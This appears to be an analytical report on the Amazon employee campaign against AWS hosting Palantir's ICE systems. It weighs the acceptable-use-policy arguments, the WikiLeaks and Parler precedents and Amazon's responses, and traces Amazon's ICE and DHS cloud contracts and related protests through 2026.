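AWS did not define "rights" in the policy. Its examples of illegal or harmful activities were child pornography, fraudulent goods, Ponzi schemes and phishing, which suggests that its lawyers had private wrongdoing in mind. A government agency enforcing immigration law is very different from these examples. But AWS listed violations of rights separately from illegal activities, so it presumably meant to cover some conduct that was not a crime. It may have meant private legal claims, such as breaches of privacy. The wording allows the employees' broader reading, in which "rights" means human rights, but doesn't require it.

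A narrower version of their argument is more convincing. ICE may have the legal authority to deport people and still break the law in how it arrests or detains them. Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, had accepted in November 2018 that customers who violated "constitutional rights" would lose access to AWS. In the United States those rights mostly protect people against the government, so Jassy's promise makes little sense unless AWS was prepared to judge its government customers.

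The employees would then have needed to show a specific violation and connect it to Palantir. Their letter described 900 people held in a space meant for 125 and women told to drink from toilets, but those reports concerned Border Patrol facilities, which belong to Customs and Border Protection, not ICE. The employees had better evidence that ICE's deportation branch used Palantir's systems, but they cited no court ruling that this use had violated anyone's rights.

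The claim about reputation was easier to prove, because protesters were calling Amazon complicit in deportations and newspapers were reporting it. But if bad publicity is enough to justify removing a customer, AWS could remove anyone who attracts a large enough protest, including an abortion clinic or an immigrant rights group. Amazon could also have replied that removing a government contractor would damage its reputation with other government customers.

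Amazon Web Services' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), the current version, no longer mentions Amazon's reputation or activities that "may be harmful to others". Instead, it bars threatening, inciting, promoting or actively encouraging violence or "other serious harm". It still forbids customers to "violate the rights of others", so anyone repeating the 2019 argument today would have to rely mainly on the clause about rights, which is unclear.

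#### WikiLeaks and Parler

AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, while the site was publishing US diplomatic cables. Boing Boing's *Amazon: Wikileaks has no right to publish the leaks* (2010) printed AWS's statement in full. AWS gave two main reasons: WikiLeaks did not own or control the rights to the classified material, and it could not plausibly have edited 250,000 documents carefully enough to avoid "putting innocent people in jeopardy". The employees cited only the danger to people. The ownership complaint has no obvious parallel in Palantir's case, because ICE supplies or lawfully obtains much of the data in its own system.

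Boing Boing thought the ownership argument was weak, since US government works have no copyright. If that is right, the danger to people was the more serious reason. That helps the employees' case, because AWS had removed a customer over harm it expected, without waiting for a court to find that anyone had been hurt.

However, AWS may have had another motive for removing WikiLeaks. Senator Joe Lieberman claimed responsibility for the removal, though AWS denied that a government inquiry had prompted it. If AWS was responding to political pressure, it did what the government wanted, while the employees were asking it to go against the government's wishes.

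Hal Roberts was studying attacks on independent media with colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center when he wrote *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* (2010). He found AWS's official explanation more worrying than pressure from Lieberman, who at least answered to voters. Under that explanation, AWS was deciding a very hard question about speech and harm on its own, with no public process. Roberts wanted companies like Amazon to adopt a proper procedure for such cases. This would have been useful in 2019 too, because the employees could have submitted their evidence about Palantir and received a reasoned answer.

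Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter, is a later and clearer example. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account over posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline the following night. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate a customer immediately for a breach, and Parler had not denied that some posts broke the policy. Such terms are standard in the industry, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog.

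The Parler case shows that AWS was willing to cut off a large customer over what its users did, and to decide for itself that the danger was serious enough. It doesn't show that Palantir was in breach. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, whereas Palantir defended its work for ICE as legitimate. Also, neither Parler nor WikiLeaks was working for the government, so AWS could remove them without interfering with a public agency.

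#### Did Amazon have to act?

The policy did not oblige AWS to remove any customer, including Palantir, even if it had plainly broken the rules. In the 2016 version, AWS reserved the right to investigate violations but expressly declined any obligation to do so. It now states only that it "may" investigate. Immigrants and Amazon's employees are not parties to the contract between AWS and Palantir, so they have no obvious way to enforce it.

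Amazon may not have needed a breach to end a customer's contract. The *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026) allows the company to do so for any reason with 30 days' notice. Federal agencies have more protection under their special terms, which provide for temporary suspension and prompt reinstatement once the agency has fixed the problem. On paper, a contractor such as Palantir is easier to remove than an agency such as ICE.

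The contract therefore let Amazon choose whether to enforce its terms, and the employees accused AWS of "choosing not to enforce" them. Their main complaint was that Amazon had enforced its rules against WikiLeaks, partly on moral grounds, but now seemed unwilling to consider doing the same to a company that served ICE.

### What Amazon replied

Amazon's executives mostly talked about facial recognition and the Pentagon, and said very little about Palantir. When Fortune asked about the June 2018 letter, the company sent a link to an earlier blog post by Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS. *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) quotes Wood's argument that it would be wrong to ban promising technologies because "bad actors" might misuse them. This doesn't really answer the letter, because the employees were worried about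 police and immigration agencies using the product as intended.

Bezos gave a broader defence at a Wired magazine conference on 15 October 2018. Google had just withdrawn from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles on artificial intelligence. Bezos said that Amazon would continue to support the Defense Department and that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on it. *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets* (Vanian, 2018) quotes him as saying leaders must "make the right decision even if it's unpopular". Defense One (2019) reported that he used almost the same line about the Pentagon in December 2019.

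At the same event, Bezos said of people who wanted to come to the United States, "I'd let them all in if it were up to me", according to AFP's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018). He was not defending President Trump's immigration policy, and he evidently thought a company could serve a government whose policies its chief executive disliked. But he was talking about national defence, and somebody could agree with him about the Pentagon while refusing to work for ICE.

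Amazon gave its fullest answer at a company-wide meeting in November 2018. BuzzFeed News published a transcript in *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. An employee asked what Amazon was doing about concerns over selling facial recognition to police and ICE, and Bezos passed the question to Jassy.

Jassy said that opinions would vary in such a large company, but that AWS felt "really great and really strongly" about Rekognition's value. He said customers had used it to help stop human trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. He added that people had also done a great deal of evil with computers, and that the world would be very different without them. He said AWS would cut off customers who broke its terms or violated constitutional rights. In a democracy, he said, the government often set the rules for technology, and Amazon would follow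 them "if and when that happens".

The benefits Jassy described are a serious reason not to ban Rekognition outright, but a weaker reason to sell it to every agency. Amazon could have kept working on trafficking and missing children while refusing to sell to ICE's deportation officers. Jassy's promise to remove abusers also depended on Amazon discovering the abuse. An employee told BuzzFeed News that it was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem", and complained that it was harder to hold leaders to an answer given at a meeting than to a written statement.

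That November, Senator Edward Markey and seven House Democrats also wrote to Bezos, asking for more information about Rekognition. One of them, Jimmy Gomez, called Amazon's replies to two earlier letters a "paste job", Biometric Update reported in *Members of U.S. Congress criticize Amazon responses in new letter*.

By July 2019, Jassy had compared facial recognition to a knife, which people can also misuse. The employees responded by citing Ownership, an Amazon leadership principle under which staff should never say "that's not my job", and wrote that leaving the consequences of their work to somebody else was not ownership.

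Amazon responded to the employees' second letter in a statement to BuzzFeed News. It said that companies and governments must use technology "responsibly and lawfully", that governments needed to clarify the acceptable uses of artificial intelligence, and that it had proposed a framework for legislation. The statement avoided the letter's main demand, that AWS stop hosting Palantir. Rules about artificial intelligence would not settle whether a cloud company should host a case management system for ICE. The statement also did not address the Acceptable Use Policy or WikiLeaks.

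### Who should decide?

Amazon could have made a better case by combining these arguments. Voters elect the government that sets immigration policy, and Congress and the courts can restrain it. A few companies host a large share of the government's data. If they withdrew whenever their executives or staff disliked a lawful policy, they would gain power over public agencies that nobody voted to give them. Other executives could later use that power to obstruct policies the letter's signers supported. Roberts had worried about much the same private power when AWS removed WikiLeaks.

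The employees disagreed with Amazon about what a supplier owes an elected government. They believed that ICE's legal authority did not entitle it to their labour, and that a company shares responsibility for abuses committed with the tools it provides. Google had just turned down government work, partly on principle, and the government could still buy elsewhere.

Amazon wanted the government, which was also its customer, to write the rules. Congress can restrict what ICE buys, so this wasn't necessarily circular. But Amazon kept selling while it waited for Congress, and it had offered Rekognition to ICE without any of the new rules it was asking for in place.

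Both arguments depend partly on how much ICE needed Amazon. The more ICE relied on AWS, the more Amazon's withdrawal would have done to stop deportations, and the stronger the objection that the company would be overruling voters. ICE could probably have moved Palantir's software to another host, in which case withdrawal would not have protected many immigrants and would hardly have overruled the voters. The employees' best argument was therefore the one about refusing to take part.

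After the July letter circulated, some of the signers' colleagues replied that they would not oppose selling technology to law enforcement in general, and others said they supported ICE's mission to enforce immigration law. A source inside the company told BuzzFeed News that the debate became heated. The signers had asked for a say in how Amazon used their work, but giving employees a say would not necessarily have led to the decision the signers wanted.

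## Whether the pressure changed Amazon's business with ICE

By December 2026 Amazon had met only part of one of the demands, by stopping police from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. It still hosted ICE's systems and worked with Palantir, and in June 2026 it signed a contract with DHS worth up to $2.56 billion.

### Dropping Palantir

ICE finished moving Palantir's case management system, ICM, to AWS. Slides that the government posted in July 2023 show that ICM ran on Amazon's cloud and had about 10,000 users worldwide, according to *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*, a WIRED analysis by Haskins. Amazon has also expanded its work with Palantir beyond ICE. In November 2024 the two companies and Anthropic announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies.

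It is less clear where ICE's newest Palantir software runs. In April 2025 ICE ordered a prototype of ImmigrationOS, a $30 million system that helps the agency choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE wrote that it needed software licences, engineering and "hosting services", and would buy them by modifying its existing ICM order. Its list of requirements doesn't name a cloud company. AWS is the most likely host because it already hosted ICM, but Palantir could have put the new system elsewhere.

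If Palantir's ImmigrationOS and ELITE run on AWS, Amazon is hosting software built for deportation, so the hosting question matters more than it did for ICM, Palantir's earlier case management system. Palantir used to say that its software served ICE's criminal investigators, but nobody can say that of ImmigrationOS. Palantir told WIRED that ImmigrationOS has "the same core infrastructure" as ELITE, an app that ICE has used since June 2025. ELITE compiles dossiers on possible deportation targets and scores how likely each person is to live at a given address.

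### Ending hosting for ICE and DHS

ICE spent more on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services in 2025 than ever before, according to Forbes' *ICE And CBP Bought A Record $140 Million In Cloud Services* (2026). These are the main AWS purchases on record for ICE, CBP and DHS as a whole since 2024:

| Buyer | Purchase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | Hosting, August 2024 to September 2025 | $28.0 million committed |
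| ICE | Cloud services, September 2025 | $25 million |
| CBP | Cloud services, July 2024 to December 2026 | Up to $276.8 million |
| All of DHS | "Cumulus" contract, June 2026, for up to five years | Up to $2.56 billion |

The first order started at $9.9 million and nearly tripled within a year, according to HigherGov. The September 2025 purchase probably replaced that order. ICE bought the hosting from Four Points Technology, the same reseller it was using in 2018. HigherGov also shows that CBP raised the ceiling on its own order through Four Points, which had been $205.8 million.

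ICE had planned for some of this growth. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Seeks Large New Cloud Contract Involving Microsoft, Amazon* reported that the agency wanted a contractor to manage its systems on the Microsoft and Amazon clouds and buy more services, for at least $100 million over five years. MeriTalk reported that in 2022 ICE signed three five-year agreements with Four Points worth up to $341.5 million. The agreement that covers the AWS hosting order in the table has a ceiling of $105.3 million, and HigherGov listed about $60 million (57%) of that as used.

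#### What ICE runs on AWS

The evidence that Amazon's servers support deportations is stronger now than in 2018, when Mijente's researchers did not list the main database of ICE's deportation branch, ERO, among the systems in the cloud. An ICE spokesperson told MeriTalk that the agency had since built an "ICE Cloud" that "supports all ICE offices", which must include ERO. According to the 2023 slides that Haskins cites, Amazon powers this cloud. The cloud holds ICE's data warehouse, a service for sharing records with other law enforcement agencies, and a hub that sends queries to ERO's database of arrests, detentions and removals. Searches of that database therefore pass through Amazon's computers, though the database itself may still be hosted elsewhere.

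Amazon is not ICE's biggest technology supplier. Haskins found that from the start of 2023 to early 2026, ICE paid Palantir at least $121.9 million and spent at least $94 million on Microsoft products and $51 million on Amazon products. CBP spent at least $158 million on Amazon products, much more than ICE did. These figures are minimums because Haskins could count only payments whose descriptions mentioned the companies or their main products.

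Some of the hosting has little to do with deportation. ICE also investigates drug trafficking and child exploitation, and Forbes pointed out that the cloud services were "not explicitly for" surveillance or enforcement. Resellers still obscure some payments. Fortune (2025), for example, found an $18.8 million ICE order for Microsoft licences under Dell's name. Haskins wrote that when ICE buys through a reseller, it isn't clear whether the technology company knows who the customer is. Amazon would struggle to claim it didn't know about ICE, since it pitched to the agency in person in 2018 and has faced protests over the hosting ever since.

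#### The Cumulus contract

DHS has started buying from Amazon directly. Each of its agencies used to buy its own cloud services, but in January 2026 the department announced Cumulus, a plan to buy them centrally at a discount. AWS was the first company to receive a contract, on 11 June, and HigherGov (2026) lists the value as $2,564,699,767. FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project* reported that the contract runs for one year, with options for four more, and that DHS expected Cumulus to save at least $142 million in its first year.

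DHS can order up to $2.56 billion in services under the contract, but it may spend far less. Some of that money could go to agencies whose main work is not immigration enforcement, such as the disaster agency FEMA. The contract provides services across the whole department, including infrastructure, software, training and professional help, according to Edwards (2026), in *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract*. So ICE and CBP should be able to use it.

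Two of Amazon's rivals also won DHS Cumulus contracts: Oracle for up to $568 million in August, and Google for up to $876 million in September, according to Edwards's *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* and *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*. DHS planned to add Microsoft as well. Amazon's contract ceiling is nearly three times Google's, which fits the 2018 finding that Amazon was probably the department's leading host. The awards to its rivals support the view that ICE could have found another host if Amazon had withdrawn.

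Amazon's role in HART, the planned replacement for the DHS fingerprint and face database, is harder to establish from contracts. HigherGov lists an AWS order worth up to $31.6 million, which ended in July 2023, as the predecessor to a planned contract for AWS support at DHS's biometrics office. That office is responsible for HART, but the order's description doesn't mention HART.

The contracts contain no evidence that the campaign slowed ICE's move to AWS, though it may have. The delays on record came from bid protests by rival companies that wanted the work for themselves, such as Oracle's objection to ICE's 2022 tender.

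### Stopping facial recognition sales

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. It said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules, and that groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the service. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice". Amazon does not appear to have lifted it since.

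The pause is narrower than it first sounded. Amazon's service terms limit it to one feature, face comparison, and to "police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to find missing people. ICE isn't a police department in the ordinary sense, and deportation is a civil matter, so on a plain reading the pause doesn't cover ICE's deportation work. When Amazon announced the pause in 2020, it did not say whether federal agencies were included.

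At least one federal agency continued to use Rekognition or planned to. In January 2024 the press noticed that the Justice Department's public list of its artificial intelligence projects included an FBI plan to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons and nudity in images and video. That would not require face comparison, so it could be consistent with Amazon's terms. ICE said in 2018 that it had no contract to buy Rekognition, and no later purchase has come to light, so the pause may not have deprived the agency of anything.

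#### Why Amazon paused police use

The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to the protests that followed George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon announced its pause two days later, after refusing the same request for two years. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law.

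Those two years of pressure still mattered because they had made Rekognition notorious. The ACLU did most of that work, including disclosing the sales to police and testing the software on members of Congress. An audit published in January 2019 by the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Amazon's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Shareholders applied a little pressure too. At the 2019 annual meeting, only about 2% of votes supported a proposal to stop selling the software to governments, though more than a quarter supported an independent study of its risks.

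No Tech for ICE probably deserves a small share of the credit. It added to the criticism in 2018 and 2019, and many of the petitions its allies delivered on Prime Day were about facial recognition. But Amazon wrote only about police and did not mention ICE, which suggests that immigration protests were not its main reason.

The pause also cost Amazon little revenue. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the company's best-known police customer for Rekognition, had been paying about $7 a month for its searches.

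### Disclosing customers and taking a public stand

Amazon does not appear to have published the list of police customers that its employees asked for in 2018, and it has not explained its work for ICE. It did not respond to Bloomberg Government about the new cloud contract or to WIRED about its sales to immigration agencies. Nearly everything outsiders know about the subject comes from government contract databases and documents, which are also incomplete. FedScoop reported that DHS blacked out its current cloud spending in the document justifying Cumulus.

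Amazon has not condemned ICE's raids or detention camps either, although employees demanded this in 2019. It had opposed the government on immigration in 2017, when it supported Washington State's lawsuit against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, which affected some Amazon staff. Andy Jassy, who defended Rekognition to employees in 2018, now runs Amazon. In January 2026 he attended a private White House screening of a film about Melania Trump on the day that a federal agent killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The protest organiser Evan Sutton cited this to Common Dreams as evidence of how close Amazon had grown to the administration, though attending a screening isn't an endorsement of deportations.

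### Protests and employee action after 2019

Activists disrupted an AWS Summit again in 2022, and Mijente restated its case against the technology companies in 2025. By then other groups were leading much of the pressure on Amazon. Truthout reported that a boycott timed for Black Friday 2025 named Amazon and Whole Foods, along with Microsoft, Dell, Home Depot, Spotify and Target. Another boycott followed in February 2026, after federal agents had killed Renee Good and Pretti in Minneapolis. Kim (2026), in *DVDs and public transit*, spoke to people who had given up Amazon, Uber or streaming services to take part. How much either boycott cost Amazon is unknown.

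Amazon workers took up the issue again on 13 February, when protesters gathered outside the company's Seattle headquarters and dumped ice on the grass. They wanted Amazon to stop hosting ICE and CBP and to end its partnership with Palantir, almost the same demands the campaign had made in 2018. Organisers counted 200 to 250 people, while others reported dozens, according to NationofChange's *Seattle protesters confront Amazon over ICE contracts and surveillance ties* (2026).

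One of the rally's organisers was Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the 2019 climate petition, which drew far more staff signatures than the letters about ICE. This gave the cause an established employee organisation, which We Won't Build It never quite became. The group recruited at the rally by handing out flyers with a link for employees. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Amazon workers rally to cut company ties with ICE* led with the workers, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many attended. La Resistencia, which had joined the 2019 Prime Day protests, also took part. Common Dreams did not list Mijente among the organisers.

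The protesters had planned a third demand, but Amazon met it the day before they arrived. Ring, its doorbell camera company, called off a partnership with Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras to police. Ring had just run a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches neighbourhood cameras for lost dogs, and many viewers imagined it searching for people. The organiser Emily Johnston took the decision as proof that companies were "waking up". It does show that Amazon responds to public anger, but that anger came from a huge television audience, and Amazon had little to lose because the link between Ring and Flock had not yet launched. Amazon also had little to lose by pausing Rekognition, whereas hosting is a much larger and less visible business.

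In November 2026, residents of Gilroy, California, were fighting both an Amazon data centre and a proposed ICE detention site, and activists there linked the two, according to *Residents in CA Agricultural Town Face Down ICE Facility* (Missé, 2026). Having both projects in the same town gives people a local reason to object to both, but it doesn't establish that the data centre would serve ICE.

Common Dreams' *Join Us in Calling Out ICE's Corporate Enablers* (2026) called for two national days of action against ICE's suppliers on 4 and 5 December. Amazon was not a featured target. De-ICE Action Network's *De-ICE National Days of Action Toolkit* (2026) directed groups without a suitable local company to target to campaigns against Enterprise, the car rental firm, and Home Depot. It also directed them to Purge Palantir, which tries to persuade cities, hospitals and universities to drop Palantir.

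### Why other companies gave way

Leaving Amazon off the list was a reasonable choice. The Nation (2026) had already classed Amazon and Palantir as "high-lift" targets, whose deeper relationships with ICE would make them harder to move. De-ICE Action Network wrote that companies used to going unnoticed "often back down fastest". Its examples include a property developer that abandoned plans to lease ICE a warehouse after a few hours of phone calls, and an architecture firm that stopped designing buildings for a detention contractor after its employees objected. (These are all successes, chosen to encourage volunteers, so they don't show how often such pressure fails.)

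Chef Software, a Seattle company whose tools help customers set up and manage servers, is the closest comparison with AWS. In September 2019 activists publicised its contract with ICE, worth about $95,000. Seth Vargo, a former employee, then deleted code he had written that many of Chef's customers relied on, and some of their systems broke. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first said, much as Amazon had, that a company should not pick and choose among government agencies. Within days he announced that Chef would let its contracts with ICE and CBP expire.

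Chef was small and depended on the goodwill of outside programmers, and a single one of them could interrupt its business in an afternoon. Amazon's employees had no comparable power. A few hundred signed an internal letter, but they never stopped work, and the letter did not threaten AWS's service.

Avelo Airlines was more exposed to pressure from customers than Amazon Web Services. It stopped flying deportees for ICE in January 2026, after months of boycotts in the cities it served. New Haven's mayor signed the petition and the city banned official travel on the airline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Avelo said the flights had not brought in enough steady revenue to justify their cost and complexity. The newspaper said it was impossible to know how much the boycott had hurt. Avelo may have stopped for the business reasons it gave, but losing passengers would have made a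 marginal contract look worse.

Mijente chose Amazon in 2018 because it had a consumer brand to protect, but underestimated how little pressure on the retail business would affect AWS. Shoppers can leave Amazon, just as travellers can avoid the airline Avelo by booking another flight, but AWS earns its money mainly from businesses and governments, for which changing hosts is slow and expensive.

Revenue from ICE can hardly explain Amazon's refusal to drop the agency. AWS took in more than $107 billion in 2024, and ICE's $28.0 million hosting order is less than 0.03% of that. Amazon had more to lose from other government customers, who might have doubted a host that dropped an agency under political pressure. Chef and Avelo could drop ICE without putting as much other business at risk.
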